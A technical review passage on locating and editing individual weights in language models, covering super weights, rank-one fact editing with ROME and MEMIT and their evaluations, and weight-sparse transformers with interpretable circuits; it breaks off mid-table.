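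A constant at one token can affect the whole text through normalisation and attention. Before each layer, the model divides the token's vector by the root mean square of its elements. If 4,095 elements have size 1 and one has size 1,000, the root mean square is about 15.7, and the ordinary elements shrink to about 0.06. According to *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2025), the token's key and value vectors become small, but the key still points in nearly the same direction as the other tokens' queries, so it attracts most of their attention. Such a token is called an attention sink. Because its value vector is small, attending to it adds little to the stream, so an attention head can use it to contribute almost nothing.

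This explanation of Llama-7B's collapse is uncertain. Yu and colleagues expected that removing the super weight would eliminate the attention sinks, but they persisted, while Su and colleagues saw them disappear in a Qwen3 model. The quarter of the super activation that remains after the removal may account for the difference. In the example above, reducing the outlier from 1,000 to 250 still leaves a root mean square of 4, four times its value without an outlier.

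Across 500 prompts, deleting the super weight roughly doubled the probability of "the", made a full stop five times as likely and made a comma ten times as likely. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the original model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%, while the edited model's most likely next token was "the", at 9.0%. "The", the full stop and the comma are among the most common tokens in English, so the edited model seems to rely on general word frequencies and make little use of the prompt.

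### Restoring the activation, enlarging the weight

Yu and colleagues deleted the super weight, then restored the super activation, a single number, in the layer where it first appears. This raised average accuracy from 35.1% to 50.1%, recovering about 42% of the loss, so the weight does not work only through that activation. The weight also multiplies neuron 7,003's activation at every other token, and the restoration leaves those contributions out.

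Even 42% may overstate the recovery. On two of the seven tests, HellaSwag and Winogrande, the published scores after restoration match the original model's to two decimal places. This looks like a copying error, since the perplexity was still 721. The other five tests give a recovery of 31%. The recovery is about 10% when measured by average loss per token (the logarithm of perplexity).

Yu and colleagues also multiplied super weights by factors of up to 3. The best factor raised average accuracy by 0.39 points in Llama-7B and by 0.04 to 0.10 points in three other models. They chose the factor using the same tests they reported, so picking the best result could alone have produced gains of this size. Identifying super weights is more useful for quantisation, because keeping them at full precision reduces the damage from rounding the other weights.

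### Outputs that fail only as a group

In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025, ICLR 2026), Qin, Yu and colleagues looked for small groups of "critical neurons". They use "neuron" for a unit in any component of the model. In the down-projection, a neuron is apparently one of the outputs, so masking it would zero a row of the matrix rather than a column.

Their program adds random noise to the embedded text 100 times and ranks the units by how much their activations change. It then masks them cumulatively from the top of the ranking until perplexity rises at least tenfold. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, masking four units raised perplexity from 17.7 to 1.6 million. A model that gave all 128,256 tokens in its vocabulary equal probability would have a perplexity of 128,256, so the damaged model was giving high probability to wrong tokens.

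The conference slides by Qin and colleagues give the number of critical neurons as 3 to 10, which holds for 15 of the 21 models in the paper. The other six needed 11 to 45, and masking 45 neurons in Qwen2.5-32B raised its perplexity only from 7.4 to 101. For three models with 70 to 72 billion weights, Qin and colleagues report scores of exactly zero on seven benchmarks. Two of these benchmarks use multiple-choice questions, on which guessing would score above zero, so the models were probably not producing usable answers.

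Masking part of a group had little effect. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct's perplexity was 17.9 in this test, and it stayed below 18.5 with any one of the four units masked and below 25 with any three masked. Normalisation could produce such a threshold. With four elements of size 1,000 in the earlier example, the root mean square is 31. Removing three of them lowers it only to 15.7, but removing all four lowers it to 1.

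Both lines of research may have found the same thing. Su and colleagues used spikes to locate four super weights in Llama-3.2-1B, all in column 1,417 of the second block's down-projection, so they connect a single neuron, in the usual sense, to four dimensions of the residual stream. These may be the four outputs that Qin and colleagues masked, though the equal number alone doesn't prove it. Redundancy of this kind would also explain why ranking units by gradient worked badly in Qin and colleagues' comparison, where masking even 1,000 units chosen that way caused only modest damage to the large models.

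### Super experts

Su and colleagues, whose paper also appeared at ICLR 2026, found that some experts in a mixture-of-experts model are indispensable, even though the model uses only a few experts for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144 experts. Three of them, one in each of the second, third and fourth blocks, produce outputs of up to 744, 540 and 430, while the largest output from any other expert is 63.5. The router gives these "super experts" exceptionally high scores for the first token. Removing all three eliminated the massive activations and about 90% of the attention on that token.

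The model's perplexity rose from 8.7 to 59.9, and its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 89.6% to 42.4%. In reasoning mode, where the model writes long answers, its score on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition fell from 80% to zero. Removing three random experts from the same layers had almost no effect.

Perplexity can miss severe damage to a model. Removing ten of DeepSeek-R1's 15,677 experts raised its perplexity only from 3.3 to 5.2 but cut its MATH-500 score from 97.6% to 4.0%. On nearly every problem, the edited model repeated itself until it reached the length limit. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts each token of text it didn't write, so it doesn't measure failures that build up as the model generates its own text.

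Su and colleagues also traced the damage in Qwen3-30B-A3B to one weight in each of the three super experts. All three weights are in row 940, which is again a single dimension of the stream. Deleting only these three weights made the model's output repetitive and uninformative.

### Whether newer models are harder to break

Wesel (2025) searched for super weights in what appear to be four mixture-of-experts models and described the results in *Language models are getting harder to kill*, a post on the company blog of Ceramic AI. Only the Qwen3 model stopped writing coherent text when Wesel deleted the candidate weights. Wesel suggests that training the router to spread tokens evenly over the experts prevents any one weight from becoming indispensable, and that Qwen3 is an exception because it balances the load over larger batches. The post includes no test of this explanation.

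The comparison is between mixture-of-experts and dense models, not between new and old ones as the title suggests. It is also weak evidence that the three surviving models are robust. The search counts a weight as a candidate only if the input and output of its down-projection both exceed 50. After the deletions, Wesel still found spikes in either the input or the output, so the source of at least some of the large activations was intact, and deleting it might have broken the models. Su and colleagues also found super experts in Mixtral and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and removing one or two of them cut average accuracy by about 27%.

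Subramanian and colleagues also conclude that the effect is not universal, because deleting the two largest down-projection weights in each of five further models, including Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-9B, changed nothing. But these results only show that size is a poor guide to finding super weights. A super weight need not be among the largest weights, as Llama-7B shows, and Su and colleagues broke Llama-3.2-1B by deleting the four weights that they had located from spikes.

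Massive activations, at least, still occur. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026), a November preprint, reports them in Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3 and finds that they grow with model size. In *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026), a June preprint, small models with 160 and 290 million weights were given a separate, protected channel for their answers, but training recreated the outlier inside it. However, Su and colleagues cite research by the Qwen team in which an extra gate after the attention calculation removed the outliers and improved performance. A model with such a gate could well be harder to break by deleting one weight. None of these deletion tests covers a model released in 2026, so the general claim about newer models remains unsupported.

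### Why the weight explains no particular answer

In another example from Wesel, Llama-7B continues "my favorite condiment is" with "mustard", but prints a string of symbols when the super weight is removed. Someone relying on a deletion test would conclude that weight [3968, 7003] is responsible for "mustard", and equally for "cold" after the sentence about winter. The model needs the weight for both answers, but the weight isn't specific to either. The super activation has nearly the same value for every prompt, so it cannot carry the information that determines which word the model chooses. That information must come from other weights, whose effects depend on an intact super weight.

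Researchers have given conflicting accounts of the weight's more specific function. Su and colleagues associate the super weights in Llama-3.2-1B with features that respond to the end of a text, and suggest that models without them cannot detect when to stop. Wesel found that Qwen3 without its super weights often stopped immediately at ordinary sampling settings, and raised the temperature to 2 to get longer samples. Both behaviours could result from the same general damage to the model.

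An important weight can be a poor one to edit. Subramanian and colleagues trained only the largest weights of OLMo-1B, between 100 and 8,192 of them, on science questions. Accuracy fell from 60.7% to about 25%, no better than guessing. Training 4,096 randomly chosen down-projection weights instead raised it to 64.2%, though they tested this with only one random seed. They call all the large weights super weights, but they selected them by size, and most of them could probably be removed individually without breaking the model. For someone looking for the weights behind one answer, the safest course is to find the true super weights first, leave them unchanged and exclude them from the ranking.

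## Changing one stored fact with a rank-one edit

A super weight affects every answer, so if a model continues "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle", some other weights must respond specifically to the Space Needle. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues looked for such weights in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights, and then overwrote individual facts. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), changes a single down-projection. Researchers still use it as a reference point, but its 2022 scores have not held up under stricter tests.

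### Causal tracing

To find where the model recalls a fact, Meng and colleagues compared three runs on the same prompt. In the clean run, a program saves the residual stream at every token and layer. In the corrupted run, it adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject, here "The Space Needle", and the model usually loses the answer. The restored run repeats the corrupted one, except that the program puts back one saved vector at one token and one layer. The score of that vector is its indirect effect:

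indirect effect = p(answer, one vector restored) − p(answer, corrupted)

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. A restored vector that raised it to 0.4 would have an indirect effect of 0.399. For a prompt of ten tokens and the 28 blocks of Qwen3-0.6B, a full map takes 280 restored runs, or 28 seconds at 0.1 seconds each.

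Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the stream helped at the end of the prompt in the last layers, which is unsurprising because the model is about to produce the answer there. It also helped at the last token of the subject's name in the middle layers, where the best single vector recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention outputs.

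Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers take in a representation of the subject and add the subject's properties to the residual stream, and that attention later copies these properties to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store any fact equally well.

### Deriving the edit

ROME treats the down-projection W as a store of keys and values. The key k is the vector of all neuron activations at the subject's last token, and the value is the output Wk. (In the per-neuron reading from the first section, each neuron has a key of its own.)

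Let the columns of K be the keys from a large sample of text and the columns of V their values. The derivation assumes that W is the matrix that minimises the squared error ‖WK − V‖². The edit should find a new matrix W + Δ that gives the chosen value v for the key k and otherwise keeps this error as small as possible. Because W is already at the minimum, adding Δ raises the error by exactly ‖ΔK‖². The problem is therefore to

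minimise ‖ΔK‖² subject to Δk = r, where r = v − Wk

The vector r is the difference between the wanted and the present output. With C = KKᵀ, the method of Lagrange multipliers gives ΔC = λkᵀ for some column vector λ, so Δ = λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ. The condition Δk = r then determines λ, and the edit is

Δ = r (C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The edit is a column vector times a row vector. The matrix C measures how heavily ordinary text uses each direction, and C⁻¹ makes the edit smaller along the heavily used ones.

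As a 2×2 example, let W have rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), so every output equals its key. The sample contains the key (1, 0) four times and the key (0, 1) once, which gives C the rows (4, 0) and (0, 1). The edit should change the output for k = (1, 1) from (1, 1) to (1, 6), so r = (0, 5). Then C⁻¹k = (0.25, 1), kᵀC⁻¹k = 1.25, and Δ has rows (0, 0) and (1, 4). For comparison, the last column of the table uses k in place of C⁻¹k.

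| Key | Occurrences in the sample | Output before | Output after ROME | Output without C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), edited | – | (1, 1) | (1, 6) | (1, 6) |
| (1, 0) | 4 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 2.5) |
| (0, 1) | 1 | (0, 1) | (0, 5) | (0, 3.5) |

Both edits write the new value, but ROME disturbs the common key less and the rare one more. Its total squared disturbance is 4 × 1² + 4² = 20, compared with 31.25 without C. With only two dimensions, the edit can't avoid side effects, but with thousands of neurons, a subject's key may overlap only slightly with most others.

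The same calculation takes a few lines in PyTorch.

```python
def rank_one_edit(W, C, k, v):
    d = torch.linalg.solve(C, k)
    return W + torch.outer((v - W @ k) / (d @ k), d)

print(rank_one_edit(torch.eye(2), torch.diag(torch.tensor([4., 1.])),
                    torch.tensor([1., 1.]), torch.tensor([1., 6.])))
```

To edit a real model, Meng and colleagues averaged k over 50 short random openings, each followed by the subject's name, so that the edit would not depend on one context. They found v by gradient descent on the MLP's output vector, with all weights fixed. This search raises the probability of the new answer and penalises changes in how the model continues "[subject] is a". They estimated C from Wikipedia text. C has one row and one column per neuron, so at 32 bits it takes 38 MB for a layer of Qwen3-0.6B and 1.2 GB for a layer of Qwen3.8-27B. The finished edit changes nearly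 every weight in the matrix, but most changes are so small that rounding to bfloat16 can erase them.

### The scores of 2022

Meng and colleagues built a test set called CounterFact from 21,919 false statements, such as "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine". An edit succeeds if the model afterwards gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. The paraphrase score applies the same criterion to reworded prompts. The neighbourhood score counts how often the old answer still has the higher probability for similar subjects where it is correct. The table shows results for GPT-2 XL, in per cent.

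| Method | New fact | Paraphrases | Neighbouring subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| The same, with a limit on each weight's change | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Fine-tuning also taught the model the new fact, but the change either spread to other people and places or failed when the prompt was reworded. ROME did well at teaching the fact, making it hold across rewordings and leaving other subjects alone. After the Curie edit, the model described Curie as a physician in several contexts and did not change the profession of another physicist, Robert Millikan. It also credited Curie with inventing the first vaccine, which was not part of the edit.

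These scores compare only two answers, so a new answer with a probability of 2% counts as a success if the old one has 1%. On an older test set, zsRE, 99.8% of ROME's edits succeeded, and accuracy on unrelated questions stayed at 24.2%. Meng and colleagues call that accuracy an insensitive measure of damage, because the questions are usually about subjects very different from the edited one.

### Single neurons and thousands of facts

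*Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021), by Dai, Dong and colleagues, took a more local approach, using integrated gradients to find neurons that contribute to a fact in a fill-in-the-blank sentence. Suppressing these neurons' activations weakened the model's expression of the fact, and amplifying them strengthened it. A user can make either change permanent by scaling the neurons' columns of the down-projection.

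Replacing a fact is harder, since the columns must then point towards a different answer. In a preliminary case study, Dai and colleagues tried adding the embedding of the new answer to the output weights of the selected neurons. In the comparison above, this raised the share of successful edits only from 22.2% to 28.7%. ROME's developers ran that comparison on a different kind of model, as Dai and colleagues had worked with BERT, which fills in blanks. Still, the result suggests that a neuron can matter for a fact without being a good place to write a new one.

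MEMIT extends ROME to many facts at once. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), by Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, reports that it handles about 100 times as many edits as earlier methods. It spreads the changes over several layers and calculates each layer's change for all the facts together. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) gives the update as

Δ = (M − WK′)K′ᵀ(C + K′K′ᵀ)⁻¹

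where the columns of K′ are the new keys and those of M their new values. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains the difference between the two methods. ROME requires the new value exactly, while MEMIT adds the errors on new and old keys and minimises the sum. In the 2×2 example, MEMIT's formula moves the second output from 1 to only 3.8 instead of 6, and in return disturbs the old keys less. Users set the balance by multiplying C by a factor.

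*Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) reports that making 10,000 edits to six layers of GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, took about nine hours, or roughly three seconds per fact.

### Where tracing points and where edits work

Meng and colleagues also tried ROME at different layers and tokens of GPT-2 XL. Edits worked best in the middle layers at the subject's last token, the region that tracing had identified. The researchers took this as confirmation that the facts are stored there. But both findings are averages over many facts. Hase and colleagues asked whether tracing an individual fact shows which layer to edit to change it.

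Hase and colleagues took 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly. ROME and MEMIT normally edit this model within layers 4 to 9, but tracing located many of the facts elsewhere, such as in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. For each fact, they applied ROME separately at nine layers and measured the rewrite score, which is the gain in the new answer's probability as a share of the largest possible gain. For example, a rise from 0.1 to 0.82 scores 0.8.

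Edits generally did not score higher at layers with larger tracing effects, which suggests that tracing does not show where to edit. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%.

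ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so the 94.7% figure probably shows that the choice of layer matters mainly because edits at the last layer work badly. Because edits succeeded nearly everywhere, tracing also had little variation in success to predict.

Further experiments partly answer this objection. Hase and colleagues added MEMIT and two forms of fine-tuning, and tried erasing or strengthening the true fact as well as replacing it. The layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, which left more for other factors to explain, but adding the tracing effect never raised the figure by more than 3.2 points. Tracing helped most, by about 3 points, when the task was to make the model give the right answer despite noise on the subject, which is the situation that tracing itself creates. The main result also held for GPT-2 XL, for zsRE, and when they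 located facts by zeroing components instead of restoring them.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information from others. Suppose that layers 16 to 20 add 4 to the score of "Seattle" relative to "Paris", and an edit at layer 6 subtracts 10. The answer changes to "Paris" although the weights in layers 16 to 20 are unchanged. This fits the conjecture that any middle MLP could store a fact, but it means that a successful edit doesn't show where the fact was stored. They still accept tracing as evidence of where the model carries information during a run. They caution that they tested only short English prompts and models of up to six billion weights.

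Later work has mostly supported them. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) examines 16 attention heads that earlier research had linked to truthfulness. The best edit to the heads' outputs made a model about as truthful as fine-tuning all its weights did, yet the paper finds that the localisation clearly fails in this case. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that tracing placed the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris at layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the wording of the prompt. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) concludes that the resources needed for tracing are hard to justify when editing.

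However, the averaged finding also holds in models that fill in masked tokens over several steps. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that MLPs in the early to middle layers at the subject's last token mediate recall in these models too. Tracing can therefore suggest a general region. Current editing methods use it in roughly this way, changing the same few layers for every fact.

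### Testing the answers people would read

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, compared the usual tests of editing with ordinary question answering. They corrected each model's wrong answers one edit at a time. Average success was about 96% under the usual tests. When Llama-2-7B-chat had to write its own answers, average success across six editing methods was 38.5%.

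The usual tests made editing look more successful than it was, for four reasons. They used the same prompt for editing and testing, and they gave credit for partly correct answers. They also fed the model the correct tokens as it generated its answer (teacher forcing), so one error could not lead to another, and they ignored any output beyond the length of the correct answer. One edited model, asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, wrote "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and then kept repeating the name, which the usual tests would count as correct.

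The 38.5% average includes two methods that store edits outside the original weights and scored 1.2% and 21.6%. MEMIT and a corrected version of ROME scored higher, as the next table shows in per cent.

| Model | ROME, usual test | ROME, realistic test | ROME, realistic test with rewording | MEMIT, usual test | MEMIT, realistic test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 95.5 | 58.5 | 41.1 | 92.9 | 55.2 |
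| Mistral-7B | 84.5 | 55.5 | 43.5 | 85.0 | 56.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 98.7 | 69.1 | 57.0 | 96.7 | 64.9 |

Much of the loss came from the model giving the right answer and then contradicting it or burying it in further text. In a separate test on Llama-3-8B without instructions in the prompt, 95.4% of the answers from the ROME-edited model were correct when Yang and colleagues cut them at the right length, but only 47.8% were correct when the model generated text until it stopped on its own.

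### Facts that follow from the edited one

When an edit changes one fact, the facts that depend on it should change too. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) explains the tests in RippleEdits, a benchmark for these effects, using an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling. If asked for the profession of Prince's sibling, the edited model should now give the new sibling's profession. It should also answer correctly when the question calls Prince "the founder of Paisley Park Records" or uses his full name. Its answer to who his mother is should not change.

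*SUIT* (2025), which introduces the method of the same name, reports results for 100 separate edits to well-known subjects. AlphaEdit, a widely used successor to MEMIT, restricts each change to directions in which the sampled keys have very small components.

| Test | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | SUIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts that follow by logic | 18.8% | 21.0% | 25.7% |
| Facts about the new answer (the sibling's profession) | 25.6% | 48.2% | 49.7% |
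| Subject described indirectly (the founder of the label) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Subject under another name | 13.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Unrelated facts about the subject | 22.0% | 59.7% | 50.0% |

The scores of exactly 0% and 100% may mean that only a few questions tested those points. But the mechanism would suggest the failure on indirect descriptions. The edit responds to a key that the model computes at the subject's name, and "the founder of Paisley Park Records" does not contain that name. The model may identify the founder as Prince only in later layers, after the edited matrix has run.

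Each edit also changes a fact in only one direction. The MEMIT paper notes that after an edit to "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple", the statement "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" needs a separate edit. In *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules*, Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and Hamada M. (2026) derived consequences from a database of facts. For both ROME and fine-tuning, they found gaps of up to 24% between scores on edited facts and scores on what those facts imply.

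### Damage from successive edits

Keeping a model up to date means adding new facts one after another, and the original methods fail at this. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) tested GPT-J on such sequences of edits. With both ROME and MEMIT, facts about neighbouring subjects deteriorated steadily. With MEMIT, the model forgot just over a third as many earlier edits as with ROME, and single edits were less likely to disable it. In the realistic test by Yang and colleagues, each of the three models answered at most 0.2% of the edited questions correctly after 1,000 successive edits with either method.

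*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, preprint, November 2026) traces the collapse to growth in the weights. Standard MEMIT computes each edit without accounting for earlier ones, so the changes can add up in proportion to the number of edits. AlphaEdit adds the keys of earlier edits to the matrix of keys to protect, which limits the growth to the logarithm of the number of edits. In the paper's tests on Llama-3-8B, both methods still failed after about 2,000 edits.

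Their remedy is an update that, after every edit, gives the same matrix as calculating all the edits so far together from the original weights. This keeps the total change below a fixed bound. The two matrices match exactly if the edit changes one layer, or several layers with independent targets. The next table gives results, in per cent, for MEMIT with this update on Qwen3-8B.

| Measure | CounterFact, 1,000 edits | CounterFact, 10,000 edits | zsRE, 1,000 edits | zsRE, 10,000 edits |
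|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited facts | 98.8 | 91.3 | 94.8 | 90.9 |
| Paraphrases | 54.4 | 49.0 | 89.1 | 84.5 |
| Unrelated prompts | 11.3 | 8.8 | 38.2 | 37.2 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.5 | 70.5 | 73.5 | 70.5 |

The model clearly survives 10,000 edits, a large improvement. Liu and colleagues also claim high performance on unrelated prompts, but the table does not support this. They define the measure as the share of prompts on which the model keeps its original output, and by that definition about nine in ten outputs on CounterFact had changed after the first 1,000 edits. If the numbers are instead the share of correct answers, they are hard to interpret without the unedited model's score. An edit counts as successful if the target is merely the most probable output, so the success rate doesn't show how the method would do in Yang and colleagues' test.

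Other recent results also come from developers testing their own methods. *ALOE* (2026), a September preprint, reports that its editor kept at least 95.5% of edits and 98.1% of unrelated answers in sequences of up to 1,301 edits on three models, while ROME and MEMIT lost almost everything on CounterFact in the two Llama models.

*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports less encouraging results for methods that edit the weights. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, ROME's scores fell to nearly zero over the sequence of zsRE edits. With AlphaEdit, the model still correctly answered 69.5% of the edited questions and 55.5% of the paraphrases, but only 8.6% of questions that required reasoning from the new facts.

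Ren and colleagues hypothesize that the damage comes from shifting a model's activations in directions where they normally vary very little. In a direction where activations normally vary by 0.001, a shift of 0.01 is ten times the usual variation. Larger relative shifts went together with worse scores for ROME and MEMIT, but the relationship was not statistically significant for AlphaEdit. The correlation is weak evidence for the cause, because shifts and errors would both grow with the number of edits under almost any explanation. Ren and colleagues do not assume that these directions carry meaning.

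Models that reason before answering are even harder to edit. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, even a single ROME edit produced the new answer only 36% of the time, and a single AlphaEdit edit 43%. Ren and colleagues saw models start with the edited fact and then return to the old one while reasoning. This would be expected if an edit overrides the old information without removing it, but they did not test that explanation.

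They also compared the editors with SCR, a method some of them had helped develop. It leaves the weights unchanged, keeps new facts in a separate text store and adds the relevant ones to the prompt. On the same reasoning model, SCR gave the new answer for 90% of the facts after the full sequence, compared with 46% for AlphaEdit and 1% for ROME. On questions that required reasoning from the new facts, SCR scored 45.3% and AlphaEdit 7.6%. SCR makes each answer slower, because the program has to search the store and the model has to read a longer prompt. Judging by these results, it is still the better choice for keeping a model's answers current, although an independent comparison would be stronger evidence. ROME remains useful for testing what changing a single matrix can do.

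## Making weights readable by sparse training or decomposition

ROME changes nearly every weight in a matrix, but no single change means much alone, because ordinary models spread each computation over many weights. To get around this, some researchers train new models while keeping most weights at zero, so that each remaining weight is used in fewer computations. Others split an existing model's matrices into simple parts, which people can read and edit instead of single weights.

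### Training with most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained sparse models at OpenAI. The models share GPT-2's general design and learned from Python code that larger models had written. After every training step, the program sets all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, keeping the same fraction in every matrix. The sparsest models keep about one weight in a thousand.

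Suppose a matrix has four weights, currently (0.80, −0.02, 0, 0), and only two may be nonzero. If the next step changes the weights to (0.79, −0.01, 0.015, 0.001), the program keeps 0.79 and 0.015 and sets the others to zero, so the third weight replaces the second. This can happen because the program calculates a gradient for every weight, including those at zero.

The model starts dense, and the number of non-zero weights it may have falls steadily, usually over the first half of training. Each neuron keeps at least four non-zero weights, which makes it less likely to become permanently inactive. Activations are limited less strictly, and about a quarter may be non-zero at each point.

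One part of the model stays dense, a table of 2,048 × 2,048 weights with one weight for each pair of tokens in the small vocabulary. It adjusts the final scores using only the latest token, so the sparse weights do not have to store which tokens commonly follow each other. The table has 4.2 million weights. A model of the usual size in these experiments, with eight layers and 2,048 dimensions, would have only about 0.4 million non-zero weights everywhere else if one weight in a thousand were non-zero.

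### Isolating the circuit for one task

Even 0.4 million weights are too many to read, so Gao and colleagues looked for the few that perform one task. They wrote 20 tasks in which the next token must be one of two, such as the single or double quotation mark that closes a string. They describe the network as nodes and edges. A node is one neuron, one channel of an attention head, or one point where a layer reads from or writes to a dimension of the residual stream. An edge is a non-zero weight that connects two nodes.

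To find the circuit, a program gives every node a switch. Switching a node off holds it at its average activation over the training data. With the model's weights fixed, the program then trains the switches to minimise

task loss + penalty × number of nodes left on

A switch has only two positions, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere, and the program uses the gradient of a smooth curve instead. It produces the smallest circuit it can find with a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right token. The program may also rescale and shift the final scores before measuring this loss.

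Circuits found this way were much smaller than those found by ranking nodes by gradient, but the search takes more compute. Tuning its settings took 256 pruning runs for each combination of model and task.

### How one model closes a string

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Two neurons in the first MLP respond to the token that opens the string, a bracket followed by a quotation mark. Neuron 985 is positive for both single and double quotation marks, so it detects that a string has opened. Neuron 460 is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.

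A head in layer 10 reads the detector through its key channel and the type through its value channel. The query at the last token is always roughly the same positive number. The head therefore attends to the opening mark, copies that mark's type to the end of the text and raises the score of the matching closing mark.

The table shows the calculation with round numbers in place of the real weights. In this example, the query and key weights together multiply the detector by 8, and the text has 20 other tokens.

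| Quantity | Double mark | Single mark | Any other token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Type | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Attention score | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Share of attention | 99.3% | 99.3% | 0.03% |
| Value copied to the end | 0.99 | −0.99 | 0 |

In this simplified version, each weight has a clear function. Reversing the sign of the weight between the type neuron and the value channel would make the model close every such string with the wrong mark. Setting the key weight to zero would spread attention evenly over all 21 tokens, so the copied value would fall from 0.99 to 0.05, leaving the model with almost no information about the type.

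Gao and colleagues found that the model could still do the task when they held every node outside the real circuit at its average, but failed when they held only the circuit's nodes at theirs. They also replaced the query with a constant across all kinds of training text. This raised the loss by 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 when they removed the query altogether, so treating the query as constant is a good but inexact approximation.

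The two neurons and two attention channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses 9 of them. Editing one of the neurons could therefore affect other behaviour through the remaining 32. Some of the circuit's nodes have the same meaning throughout the training data, while others also respond to something else.

### A circuit that predicted a failure

Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages an opening-bracket signal over all tokens so far, and a later head compares the average with a threshold. In ten tokens, one opening bracket gives an average of 0.1 and two give 0.2, so a threshold of 0.15 would separate a flat list from a nested one. In a nested list of 100 tokens, the average is 0.02, so the model should mistake it for a flat list.

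The full model failed on long nested lists, as this account predicts. Unmatched opening brackets in an earlier comment caused the opposite error, making the model treat a flat list as nested. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, so the weakness is not unique to sparse models.

This circuit is much harder to read than the one for strings. The six channels in the account have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the account omits 11 attention channels and 48 neurons with another 1,217 edges. Gao and colleagues interpreted three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each, and had picked circuits that looked simple.

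### What sparsity costs

Across the 20 tasks, circuits in a sparse model were about one sixteenth the size of those in a dense model with the same training loss. Gao and colleagues measure size in edges, which puts dense models at a disadvantage because the program removes nodes and never single edges. If four neurons read from four channels, a dense model has 16 edges between them even when 12 of the weights are tiny. Some of the sixteenfold difference may therefore come from negligible weights.

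Making a model sparser without widening it simplifies its circuits but worsens its predictions. Widening it while keeping the same number of non-zero weights improves both. A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as a dense model of similar ability, both to train and to run. Graphics processors multiply solid blocks of numbers very fast but gain little from scattered zeros. Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and they think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable dense ones.

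The researchers have released the weights, the circuits and code to display them. The usual model, with eight layers and 2,048 dimensions, has about 0.4 billion weights, including zeros, which take up as much space as other numbers in an ordinary file. At 32 bits per weight, that is 1.7 GB. The string circuit comes from a deeper model, and twelve layers of the same width would take 2.5 GB. Models of this size should run on an ordinary laptop, and a user can edit a released circuit without repeating the search for it.

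*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, a July 2026 preprint, examines individual weights in one of these coding models and in two small story-writing models, one sparse and one dense, with Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model, as a control. It reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. The paper also counts every zero as trivially interpretable. In a model with 999 zeros per thousand weights, that alone would make 99.9% of the weights readable, so the share among non-zero weights is more informative.

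Sparse models could also help explain dense ones. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with small translation layers, called bridges, that convert its activations into those of an existing dense model and back. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and used a bridge to apply the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark. A second edit, which concerned whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. Both edits changed the dense model's activations, not its weights.

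### Splitting a matrix into rank-one parts

Parameter decomposition splits each weight matrix of a dense model into a sum of rank-one parts uvᵀ. Each part multiplies u by the dot product of v and the input, then adds the result to the output.

The same matrix can be split in many ways. The second matrix of the small network in the first section has rows (3, 1) and (0, 2). Two of its possible splits are:

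| Split | Part 1 | Part 2 | Parts needed for A | Parts needed for B |
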